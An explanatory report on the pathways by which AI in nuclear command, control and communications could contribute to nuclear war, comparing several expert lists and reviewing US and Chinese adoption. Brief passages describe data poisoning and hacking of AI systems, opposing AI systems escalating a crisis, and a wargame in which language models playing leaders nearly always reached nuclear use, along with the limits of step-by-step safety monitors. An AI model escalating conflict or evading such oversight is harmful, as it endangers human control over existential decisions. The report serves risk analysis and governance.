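# How AI in nuclear command, control and communications could lead to nuclear war: the pathways and their ranking

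## How a nuclear order is made and where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond, and send or withhold a nuclear order. The American version comprises perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). It must meet the traditional "always/never rule", under which the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never without that order (Hays, *On the Precipice*, 2026).

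Computers have helped to meet both demands since the 1950s. Newer forms of artificial intelligence (AI) could do far more of the work, and specialists disagree about whether that would make nuclear war more or less likely. They tend to argue about pathways, the chains of causes that lead from a use of AI to the use of a nuclear weapon. To judge a pathway, it helps to know which step in making a nuclear order it affects, who acts at that step, and how many minutes they have.

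Nearly all the public detail is about the American system, and other states do things differently. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that India and Pakistan place authority in collective bodies under their prime ministers, and that China runs a simpler system with no Cold War hardware to refit. Russia's system is the closest to the American one. Blair (2007) wrote that both Moscow and Washington gear their systems to "launch on warning", which means firing before the incoming missiles land.

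### Three kinds of software

The term AI covers programs that work and fail in different ways. In a rule-based program, engineers write the instructions, the same input always gives the same output, and someone can later trace why an alarm went off. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), early warning (the satellites, radars and analysts that report a possible incoming attack) relies on such programs. The software identifies a launch, calculates the missile's path and passes this information to human operators to check.

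A pattern-recognition model learns from examples instead of following such a list of rules, adjusting a vast number of internal values until its outputs fit the data. Lin stresses in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a person who inspects those values generally cannot tell why the model reached a given conclusion. Such models are good at picking objects out of messy images and signals, but they are brittle. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, cites tests in which rotating an object in a picture made some of the best image classifiers misclassify it. Models for nuclear warning also lack a stock of real nuclear attacks to train on, which better engineering will not change, so much of their training data has to come from simulation.

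Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, also learn from data, in their case enormous amounts of text. One model can do many tasks: summarising intelligence, drafting a menu of options or, as an "agent", carrying out a chain of steps without a person prompting each one. Some 30 nuclear and AI specialists met for a workshop in February 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' report on it, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), found rule-based software already in use at several points in US nuclear forces and probable interest in pattern recognition, but reached no conclusion about language models.

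### From sensor to launch

The hardest case for the system is a large surprise attack. Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer, worked out in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* how the available minutes would be spent if Russia fired land-based missiles and the president chose to retaliate before they landed.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust |
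| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and call in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars pick up the missiles in flight |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon transmits it |
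| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |

The satellites detect a launch almost at once, but warning officers want confirmation. The Congressional Research Service describes a standing practice of using two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The missiles take about ten minutes to come into the radars' view, and *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) points out that a president under pressure might order a launch before the radar data arrive. Meanwhile, human analysts compare the data with other intelligence.

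Early warning has a longer history of automation than any other step. Hays traces it from the radar networks of the 1950s to satellites of the 1970s that recognised missile plumes by their infrared signature. Mishra and Reiner report that a more recent program, Pathfinder, merges data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command. Pattern recognition could also separate missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight, or warheads from decoys, and Saltini and colleagues expect this to reduce false alarms. That is plausible for familiar sources of error, because engineers can test the software on them repeatedly, but much less plausible for new kinds of error, on which brittle models do worst.

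If the warning holds up, officers at the Pentagon's command centre bring progressively more senior people into a conference call until they reach the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably skip the ranks in between. AI would enter here as decision-support software that sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options for a human who decides. A language model could condense incoming intelligence into a briefing. Hays imagines wargaming tools that estimate, during a real crisis, how the adversary would respond to each American move.

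The specialists at the 2025 workshop considered decision support one of the riskier uses of AI, along with planning and targeting. The stakes there are high, reliable data on how adversaries behave in a nuclear crisis are scarce, and people have little time to check an output. Some participants hoped that faster analysis would give the president longer to think. Others feared that it would encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict.

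The president chooses from a book of prepared strikes, so simplified that a former military aide likened it to a Denny's breakfast menu. Over years of work, planners select targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers review the result. Knight-Boyle says planners can also build a new option during a crisis, though only a small one if time is short. Software could plot a cruise missile's flight path, one of Lin's examples, or re-rank targets as new intelligence comes in. A mistake at this stage would be hard to notice, because a president with minutes to choose has no practical way to check how the options were prepared.

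The president confirms their identity by reading out a code from a card known as the biscuit. The command centre turns the president's choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Crews compare the codes in the message with those in their own safes. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 silo missiles, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part. Nobody can recall a missile once it has left.

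AI could watch these networks for intruders and route messages around jamming or damage. Hays rates automatic rerouting a medium risk because it might unintentionally cut a key decision-maker out of the conversation. He rates predictive maintenance, which means forecasting which parts will fail, a low risk, and the workshop participants agreed. Lin finds no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision, and the United States has promised to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take part before an action goes ahead. The contested uses lie between maintenance and the launch decision, and in most of them a person still decides, but software has shaped what that person sees.

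### How long the leader has

The deadline comes mainly from the silos, whose positions are fixed and known. To be sure of using the missiles in them, a president has to launch before the incoming warheads arrive. Those missiles can fire within about two minutes of receiving an order. Submarines take about 15 minutes according to Knight-Boyle, and 12 according to Lewis in *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*. In Blair's timeline, they start firing only after the first Russian warheads have exploded. That delay matters little for submarines at sea, because an attacker would struggle to find them. The worry is that a strike on the command system might prevent a president from reaching them with an order.

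Estimates of how much of the half hour the president would have to decide vary. A Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority cites analysts who put it at less than ten minutes. Blair's timeline leaves seven. Lewis allows two or three at best, after subtracting the time it takes to establish that an attack is under way. These figures all assume missiles launched from Russian soil, but missiles from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in half the time. In Blair's timeline, the president's briefing ends at minute 10 and the silos need about five minutes between the order and the first launch, so an attack that landed at minute 15 would leave no time to deliberate.

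It is less clear how often a president would face such a deadline. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required by law, argues that leaders would go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out options, rather than moving straight from warning to launch as is usually assumed. They could always choose to wait, and in a regional war they might have hours or days. The study considers a massive American launch against no real threat extremely unlikely. It sees more danger in a misjudgement during a war already under way, when leaders know too little about what the enemy has done and why. Blair, by contrast, called much of the process quasi-automatic and said that one could reasonably describe it as "going to war by checklist".

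The risks from AI depend on which side of this disagreement is right. If leaders have only minutes to decide, the reliability of the warning software matters most. If nuclear crises build over days, software that summarises intelligence and compares options has many more chances to mislead people, though they also have more chances to catch its errors.

### Second strikes, stability and shared satellites

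Submarines also give their owner a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When both sides have it, neither can expect to avoid retaliation by striking first. This is the main basis for strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or in rushing to arm. AI could upset this condition even if it isn't used in launch systems. Lin gives the example of a state that combines AI with advanced sensors to locate the other side's submarines. If it succeeded, that state would have more reason to attempt a disarming first strike.

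Entanglement is the use of the same satellites, networks or bases for both nuclear and conventional forces. Most American NC3 systems serve both. The military hardened its AEHF communications satellites to carry a president's orders through a nuclear war, but Hays notes that they mostly handle conventional traffic. An enemy who wanted only to disrupt a conventional campaign would therefore have good reason to attack them, and Washington would have to guess whether a nuclear strike was coming next.

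### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A government escalates deliberately when it knowingly crosses a line. A state that attacked believing it had found every enemy submarine would be escalating deliberately.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side's deliberate act worsens a conflict by crossing a line that it did not know mattered to the other. Lin imagines an AI authorized to attack, by non-nuclear means, the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the same satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may take their loss for a strategic threat, even though the attacker did not intend one.

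Accidental escalation begins with an error or a malfunction. In November 1979 a training tape in a live American warning computer produced a false alarm, which officers recognised in time. Lin argues that an AI judging from the sensor data alone would almost certainly have called the attack real. A realistic training tape contains exactly what the sensors would show in a real attack, so the only way to spot the mistake was to check something other than the sensors. Accidental escalation can overlap with deliberate escalation, since a president who retaliated after a false alarm would be giving a deliberate order. Writers on the subject usually count that case as accidental because the attack that prompted the order never took place.

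### AI outside the nuclear system

The AI in Lin's satellite example belongs to the conventional forces, so even a complete ban on AI in NC3 would not prevent that scenario. Those forces are also further along in adopting AI. Mishra and Reiner point to Israel and Ukraine, which have used AI for intelligence analysis and reconnaissance in war. The Pentagon is building a network that connects sensors, weapons and command posts across all the services and uses AI to combine their data. The network is meant for conventional operations, but Hays considers its core tools directly relevant to nuclear forces as well.

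AI can also affect what leaders and their publics read and hear. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried about mass manipulation of a population through the internet and social media. False information could also affect early warning. Chambers and colleagues explain that analysts judge whether a missile warning is genuine partly by the international situation, which normally helps them dismiss false alarms. But if forged reports had persuaded analysts that the other side was preparing to attack, this check would make a false alarm seem more credible.

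## The Bulletin's pathways and other expert lists

Specialists who warn about AI and nuclear war usually list several dangers and give a paragraph or a chapter of argument for each. Several lists have appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945 and that sets the Doomsday Clock. Others come from arms control institutes, expert workshops and individual scholars. The lists overlap a good deal, but authors give the same cause different names, and very few say which danger they consider the greatest.

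The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Artificial Escalation’* (2023) offers a broad list. The article accompanied a short film from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In the film, set in 2032, the United States and China have put AI throughout their NC3 systems to give commanders better intelligence and more time, and the result is a catastrophe. The article gives five reasons not to do this in reality:

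- AI systems on opposing sides could react to each other in unpredictable ways and push a crisis to extremes, even if each side had tested its own system carefully.
- Developers would have to train the systems on synthetic data, and they would have to invent those data without knowing the full extent of an adversary's capabilities.
- Attackers could hack the systems or poison their training data by planting misleading examples, and a failure in one part of a network could spread to the rest.
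- AI-made misinformation makes it harder to tell what is true, while automation reduces the personal contact through which adversaries have reassured each other in the past.
- People under stress tend to defer to a machine's suggestion.

The article assigns no probability or weight to any of the five pathways, so this order is not a ranking. It also credits the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) with a list of eight risks: faster warfare, accidental escalation, misperception of an opponent's intentions and capabilities, erosion of human control, first-strike instability, unpredictable AI, penetration of AI systems by an adversary, and arms racing.

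### Launch by machine

Neither list includes the best-known scenario, in which a computer decides to fire. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) writes that most people think first of "killer robots" and of leaders who hand the decision to a machine. Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, considers that unlikely and expects governments to adopt AI that advises leaders instead. Peter W. Singer, a scholar of military technology, agrees in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, June 2026). He argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon, but that it makes people more likely to start one through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

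Governments have concentrated on the scenario that Ford and Singer find least plausible. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The American and Chinese presidents endorsed that principle in November 2024. Singer finds fear of this scenario at the United Nations, in the US Congress, and among the reasons that states such as California give for limiting advanced AI.

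A few experts want more automation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quotes a proposal for an American system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" with predetermined responses. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision, unless one reads "seriously" narrowly. The main argument against worrying about machine launch is that leaders have little reason to give up their most important power, though a leader who expected to die in the first minutes of an attack might be willing to.

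If Ford and Singer are right, a promise to keep a human in the loop protects mainly against an unlikely event. Advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit organisation in Washington, raised a similar concern when they discussed how fast commercial innovation might upset a nuclear policy that consists largely of replacing Cold War arsenals. They feared that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other new technologies can make that person's information unreliable (NTI, 2025).

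### How people could lose control while staying in charge

*'Artificial Escalation'* describes people willingly handing over control to AI while believing that they still have it, a scenario it considers more realistic than the usual stories of a rogue machine or a malicious user. An officer can reject a recommendation, but doing so confidently requires understanding both the situation and how the software arrived at its answer, which even its designers cannot fully explain. A tired officer in a crisis knows less than the designers, has less time, and may have lost contact with the other side. Accepting the recommendation is then the easy choice, and it still formally satisfies the rule that a human must decide.

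Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. It requires advice that somebody could refuse. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, warns that AI spread across many parts of NC3 could cause a problem before that stage, by giving leaders false confidence in the information they see. For example, one program might merge radar tracks, another sort intercepted messages and a third condense the results into a page. A president reading that page would have no recommendation to resist, but any errors would already be in the description of the facts.

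Neither argument shows that deference makes things worse overall. Software that correctly identified a false alarm would help only if officers believed it, and an officer who distrusted all machines could be as dangerous as one who trusted them all. The effect of deference depends on whether people can tell when the software is right and when it is wrong. The lack of real attacks makes this hard for the officers too, because they have no record by which to judge the software.

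### Bad judgement on good information

In another Bulletin article, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if its software were perfect. It could do so, they write, without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending any harm, by acting on existing human weaknesses. Slovic is a psychologist who has long studied how people respond to large numbers of victims.

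One of these weaknesses is psychic numbing. People's concern does not keep pace with the number of people who suffer, and sometimes falls as the number rises. A person can understand "a million deaths" as a figure without grasping the lives behind it. People's attention is also limited. In a crisis, a leader may focus on a vivid, immediate goal, such as saving troops or ending a war, and give little weight to a ruined climate, failed harvests, mass starvation and the collapse of health care, which are far worse but seem remote.

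The article supports this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. They read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. The choice was to continue the war or to drop a nuclear weapon on a major city, which would end it sooner and without further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% among participants told that it would kill 100,000 civilians, and four percentage points lower, at 27.6%, among those told that it would kill 2 million.

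Participants later saw both strikes side by side and reconsidered. Support for the one that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1%, so people could tell the two apart once they could compare them. But the share who chose either nuclear strike rose to 40%, and most of them chose the one that would kill 100,000, which seemed moderate by comparison. Slovic and Lin describe this as a "better nuclear bomb" mindset.

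The first result could reflect the nuclear taboo, the shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong or unthinkable, rather than numbing. About seven in ten participants rejected the strike in either version, and anyone who would refuse to use nuclear weapons whatever the death toll would reject both. Numbing is a better explanation for the minority who approved the strike.

The second result is harder to explain away and matters more for AI. A president chooses from a prepared menu of strikes, and here changing the menu alone changed how many people were willing to use nuclear weapons. Slovic and Lin point to a current Pentagon review intended to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis. Decision-support software that drafted additional options could have the same effect, even if all its information were accurate. Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate information would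 not by itself make leaders give enough weight to the suffering a strike would cause, and they call for institutional guardrails to protect leaders from their own worst impulses.

The participants in this experiment did not use AI. They were ordinary citizens answering a hypothetical question, with no advisers and nothing at stake, whereas a president would hear from generals and lawyers and have to live with the result. The survey is good evidence that people judge mass death inconsistently. The authors argue that AI would make this worse in a real crisis, but the survey did not test that.

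### Forged, misread and excessive information

Slovic and Lin argue that AI can now produce warnings, images, reports and interpretations faster than people can absorb them, and stress that these may be false, ambiguous or entirely accurate. They imagine a military exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving. An uncertain and worried official reads the movement as possible hostile preparation. But a government that fears an attack also sends its launchers out, because missiles are harder to hit on the road than in a garage. Even a sharper picture of the launchers would not show why they left.

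Lin had discussed corrupted information environments in March 2026 in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, also in the Bulletin. The article defines them broadly to include falsehoods, whether deliberate or not, provocative or intemperate messages, true but misleading statements, and material that only distracts from something important. Large language models can generate all of this in enormous quantities. They also require much less skill than earlier methods, so more people could try to disrupt a crisis, including people outside the governments involved.

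In a passage that the Genetic Literacy Project (2026) reprinted, Lin gives reasons why such material might have an outsized influence. Its makers can tailor it to particular targets, produce it at scale, and design it to exploit weaknesses in how people think and in how nuclear command and warning institutions work. It can then affect the early assessments on which later decisions build. According to the newsletter of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), one of the article's three scenarios concerns Taiwan, another the United States and North Korea, and the third a NATO exercise. Tension could build for days in these settings, which would give a forgery time to circulate and officials time to expose it.

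That last point somewhat weakens the case for this pathway. A fake video cannot change what warning satellites and radars detect, so a forgery has to work indirectly, through analysts' expectations or public pressure on leaders. It could also make officials doubt a genuine message. *‘Artificial Escalation’* points out that adversaries have historically kept some trustworthy channels open even while spreading disinformation about each other, and predicts that these channels will wither as automation replaces personal contact. That prediction holds only if governments come to rely on the machines and neglect the telephone, since using AI does not require two presidents to stop calling each other.

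Forged, misread and excessive information need different remedies. Authentication helps against a forged order or video, but it doesn't help the official who misreads the launchers. That official needs a way to ask the other side what it is doing, or at least a colleague who will suggest a harmless explanation. The obvious remedy for too much information is software that summarises it, but this brings back the problem of false confidence.

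The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* also begins with disinformation, the first of three channels that it describes as reinforcing one another. Such reinforcement is plausible, because an official with little time and too many reports is easier to fool. A list of separate dangers may therefore understate their combined effect.

### Two meanings of speed

Almost everyone who lists these dangers mentions speed, but they mean different things by it. The first reason in *‘Artificial Escalation’* describes a flash war, in which automated systems interact and escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. The idea is modeled on the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within an hour. Each side can test its own software, but not against the other side's, which is secret and may be unpredictable by design.

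Slovic and Lin expect AI to speed up escalation spirals between human decision-makers. In these spirals, one government takes a precaution, a rival sees it as a threat and responds, and the first government treats the response as confirmation of its fears. Such spirals are much older than AI, but faster detection and analysis leave less time between steps for someone to telephone the other side or have second thoughts. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, similarly warned that faster and more automated warfare would leave less time and space for calming a conflict.

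The distinction matters for prevention. To stop a flash war, governments could forbid certain automated systems from acting without approval, but that rule would not prevent a spiral in which officials approve every step.

Technologies other than AI also shorten the time available for a decision, so attributing all of the lost time to AI would exaggerate its contribution. The Irregular Warfare Center says that Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons both reduce the time between detecting a launch and having to respond, and considers that time shorter now than at any point since the Cold War.

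Hiranya Peiris, an astrophysicist at Cambridge, adds a different concern in another Bulletin article, *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (2026). The safety rules built into today's AI models check whether the next action is acceptable, but not where a series of actions is heading. Peiris's nuclear example is a wargame at King's College London in which commercial language models played opposing leaders. In Peiris's reading, no single move broke a rule, yet nearly all the games ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

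Engineers monitor the whole course of events for robots and self-driving vehicles, whose possible actions are known and limited in number. The monitor needs a list, drawn up in advance, of the ways things can go wrong. Peiris argues that nobody can write such a list for an AI agent with open-ended tasks, because the agent can reach an unforeseen outcome by a route it puts together along the way.

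This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an agent to manage part of a crisis. It is less serious for software that only advises, because the official who receives the advice can ask where it leads. Human leaders have also stumbled into wars through steps that each looked reasonable, but an agent can take many more steps before anyone checks them.

### Weapons, networks and arms races

The pathways so far concern what people and machines believe during a crisis, while others concern the military balance before one begins. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), divides its assessment of risk into NC3, the credibility of second-strike forces, and non-nuclear weapons that use AI. It sorts dangers by the part of the military in which AI appears, whereas the older SIPRI list names harms. It covers human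 control, one of the eight risks on that older list, in a chapter separate from the risk assessment.

Two of the three areas in that arrangement lie outside NC3, which can be easy to miss in a list of harms. Lin's examples of the hunted submarines and the shared satellites fall in those two areas.

Enthusiasm for AI can lead people to overestimate the threat it poses to submarines. Lin (2025) pointed out in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, slides for a November 2025 meeting of Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear arms, that machine learning is a form of statistics and cannot break the laws of physics or create facts that did not exist. Software could find a submarine only if a sensor had picked up a trace of it. But fear of AI-assisted tracking might do damage even without such a trace, because a government that doubts its submarines are safe may act on that doubt.

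Cyberattack appears on several lists. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* includes it as one of four pathways, but notes that cyberattacks do not depend on AI. How much AI adds to the risk depends on whether nuclear weapons run on technology modern enough to hack, how much more capable AI makes attackers, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. AI could instead make nuclear war less likely if a country used it to find and repair the holes in its own systems, and this made its weapons more secure or merely persuaded people that they were.

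Unlike all of these, arms racing can lead to nuclear war only indirectly, by making governments careless. *'Artificial Escalation'* warns that competition puts speed ahead of safety, so a military may install a system before it has finished testing it. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, other scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican and called for a halt to the arms races in AI and nuclear weapons. According to Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) in *AI for peace*, the assembly warned that combining the two technologies was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions. The declaration is an appeal to governments and the public, and the standing of its signatories adds little to the evidence for any particular pathway.

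### Where the lists agree

The table compares the main headings or claims of five lists, in wording close to the original. A dash means that an item is not one of that list's main headings or claims.

| Pathway | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) | SIPRI's eight risks | Su and colleagues | Slovic and Lin | Singer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation at speed | Adversarial AI systems interacting | Faster warfare | – | Faster escalation spirals | Machine speed |
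| False, misread or excessive information | Uncertainty about what is true | Misperception | – | Information overload | Miscalculation |
| Faulty software | No real training data | Unpredictable AI | – | – | – |
| Deference to machines | Human deference | Erosion of human control | – | – | – |
| Weaknesses of human judgement | – | – | – | Blind spots such as numbing | – |
| Attacks on software and networks | Cyber vulnerabilities | Penetration by an adversary | – | – | – |
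| Threats to retaliatory forces | – | First-strike instability | Second-strike credibility | – | – |
| AI in conventional forces | – | – | Non-nuclear weapons | – | – |
| Arms racing | Background cause | Arms race dynamics | – | – | Arms racing |

Two headings do not fit into any row. "Accidental escalation", one of SIPRI's eight risks, is an outcome that several of these pathways could produce. "NC3", from Su and colleagues, is a place where most of the pathways in the first six rows could occur. The dashes in their column mostly reflect this sorting by place rather than disagreement.

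Speed and bad information have the widest support, each appearing on four of the five lists, but some of that agreement is only in the wording. The row on speed includes both flash wars and escalation driven by people, though a government would need different measures against each. The row on information also groups different problems, since "miscalculation" could cover a forged video, a misread launcher or a leader who overestimates an army.

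Authors also use several names for one cause. "Human deference", "erosion of human control" and the warning that a human in the loop may not be enough all describe a person who formally decides but no longer exercises independent judgement. Counting them as three dangers would give that cause too much weight.

Adding up SIPRI's eight risks would be especially misleading because a single scenario can involve most of them. For example, two rivals race to deploy warning software that neither has tested properly. The software behaves unpredictably, one side misperceives the other's intentions, events move too fast for anyone to check, and the conflict escalates by accident. This involves five of the eight risks, or six if one counts the loss of human control.

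None of the five lists has a heading for the erosion of the nuclear taboo. Slovic and Lin come closest, since their survey concerns how readily people accept the use of nuclear weapons. They point out that people who think of a strike as protecting troops or punishing an aggressor may see it as virtuous. But they attribute this to permanent features of human psychology, whereas an eroding taboo would be a change in what people consider acceptable.

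### What expert opinion can establish

Expert review is a good way to find mechanisms and rule out impossible ones. Someone who knows how a warning centre works can explain where a bad summary would enter and who might catch it. Lin's reminder about physics and Ford's judgement about what leaders would plausibly delegate draw on knowledge that most people lack. Reviewers can also identify what would have to be true for a pathway to matter, as Rethink Priorities does for cyberattack.

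These lists are much weaker evidence of how likely a pathway is. When several reviews name the same danger, they may have taken it from one another. Lin wrote or co-wrote four of the works discussed here. Slovic and Lin refer readers to the Bulletin's earlier article on the information environment for how AI affects it, and *'Artificial Escalation'* takes eight of its risks from SIPRI. Peiris and the Irregular Warfare Center cite the same wargame from King's College London. There are therefore fewer independent judgements than publications.

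How organisations gather opinions can add to this. NTI interviewed 32 leading experts, but its advisers had already raised the concern about the human in the loop beforehand, so the interviews could refine that concern but were not a neutral test of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable held that February. People at a roundtable hear one another's views, which helps them correct mistakes but also draws them towards agreement.

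Experts tend to find the dangers their training has prepared them to see. The list that includes psychic numbing has a psychologist among its authors, and the two lists that mention threats to retaliatory forces come from an arms control institute. This is a good reason to read several lists together, and not to treat an item as unimportant just because only one list includes it.

Most of these authors were looking for ways AI could do harm. Lin describes the prevailing view of AI in nuclear weapons systems as mostly negative, and considers the worries about stability and escalation reasonable but only a small part of what analysts should discuss. A fair estimate of the risk would subtract the cases in which better software recognised a false alarm or repaired a weak network, which a list of dangers leaves out.

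Secrecy could also easily lead readers to underrate cyberattack as a pathway. Rethink Priorities sensibly asks anyone who discovers a specific way to hack nuclear weapons to be careful about publishing it. That caution means the public case for cyberattack will remain vague even if the private case is strong.

The Doomsday Clock illustrates how little a confident expert verdict may reveal about probability. Singer notes that it stands at 85 seconds to midnight, partly because of fears about AI in nuclear decisions, and that it stood at 12 minutes just after the Cuban Missile Crisis. If the Clock were a measurement, the present would be many times more dangerous than the period just after the closest approach to nuclear war. The Clock makes more sense as a committee's warning, and most of the lists are warnings too. Ranking the pathways would require estimating how much AI adds to each danger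 compared with the same crisis without it. Of the lists described here, only the one from Rethink Priorities includes its author's own weights.

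## What nuclear-armed states use and have promised

How much AI adds to these dangers depends on how much of it governments have put into their nuclear systems, and they disclose little about this. Officials have confirmed a handful of uses, mostly American, and say they want more. Analysts infer the rest from contracts, technical journals and the known features of weapons. So a claim that a country "uses AI in its nuclear forces" may be based on a general's testimony or only on a guess about what a missile would need.

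### The United States

The United States publishes far more about AI in nuclear systems than China or India, according to Saalman's survey for SIPRI, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). Even so, the confirmed American uses are modest. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the existing American early-warning systems as semi-automated, with software helping to detect and track possible launches. Specialists at a 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop also said that most of the existing AI is in early warning and signal processing.

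The nuclear laboratories are adopting AI faster. Saalman reports that in early 2025 OpenAI planned to supply its models to up to 15,000 of their scientists and, with Microsoft, to install one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Some of the work concerns the security of nuclear weapons and materials. This brings language models into the organisations that design the weapons, but not into the chain that leads to a launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* treats using AI to model ageing warheads as less risky than using it for early warning or decision support, though an insecure model could still leak technical data about the weapons.

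Much of the evidence about AI in the weapons themselves is inference. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI on the Trident submarine missile, and the Minuteman III silo missile has a navigation system that does not learn. There are signs that the B-52 bomber uses AI for maintenance and mission planning. Saalman reasons that the B-2 bomber probably does too, because it needs similar capabilities, which is a sensible guess that nobody has confirmed. The Air Force's Nuclear Weapons Center also lists areas with potential for AI, including the voice conferencing that would connect the president with commanders in a crisis. The list shows interest in AI but does not show that anyone has installed it.

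In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, called machine learning "a force multiplier" and added that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also said that it needed data scientists and better platforms, and that there was a gap to bridge before the nuclear systems could adopt machine learning, which suggests that the command had adopted little by then. The word "accelerate" leaves open whether faster analysis would give a president more time or less, a question that divided the 2025 workshop.

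Old equipment has slowed adoption. Much of the American NC3 system is too old to run AI in operations, and its modernisation was still at an early stage in 2025. The workshop's participants saw this as a chance to decide where AI belongs before engineers build it in. But they knew of no government guidance for judging a proposed use, or for comparing it with changes that need no AI, such as a change of doctrine that could give a president more time.

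A year later, participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable thought new uses of AI were appearing faster than ways to test them. Policymakers did not understand the models well enough to write precise rules, and developers did not know enough about nuclear operations to predict how their software would behave in them. The Pentagon had adopted an "AI-First" strategy that January. In June, President Trump ordered it to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping the systems controllable, and to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

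These orders apply to the armed forces as a whole. Singer writes in AI Frontiers that militaries are rapidly adopting AI, but not for nuclear decision-making. Nothing in the American documents contradicts him if "decision-making" means the choice to launch, but they show interest in using AI for the steps before that choice.

### China

China's government explains the principles of its nuclear policy but says very little about how its forces operate. In a November 2025 white paper, it mentions strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response as capabilities it is building. Most of what outsiders know about the command system comes from secondary sources. A study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, concluded that a launch order would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the missile units. Singer adds that only the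 commission's chairman has the authority to order a launch, and doubts that such a leader would hand it to a machine.

Saalman's survey is more definite about China's use of AI in its summary than in its body. In a list of systems that incorporate AI, the summary states that China "has integrated" precision guidance into the DF-26 missile and decision-making functions into its H-6N and H-20 bombers. The body states only that AI "would" improve the DF-26's ability to hit moving ships, and that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion". The evidence for some of the research is stronger. A state missile company began work in 2015 on recognising targets by combining data from several radars, and an air force academy has reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic weapons. Both would be useful for early warning, but neither report establishes that a Chinese warning centre relies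 on the result.

Military purchasing records offer firmer evidence of demand. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have examined thousands of them, and Saalman cites several contracts from the centre's 2021 study. One was for software that supports decisions and modelling, and another was for a system that processes text in several languages. A third was for an "early warning" platform, but it warns of cyberattacks, not missiles.

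None of the contracts that Saalman cites is for nuclear command. The absence of such projects from open records is only weak evidence that they don't exist, because China has every reason to keep them secret. It could use classified contracts, or give the work to a state-owned arms company without a public tender. The absence does rule out a nuclear AI programme that China buys openly. The open contracts also show what the armed forces want, and a decision-support tool bought for conventional war could later reach nuclear staffs. The Rocket Force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles, so even a contract that named it would not show which kind the software was for.

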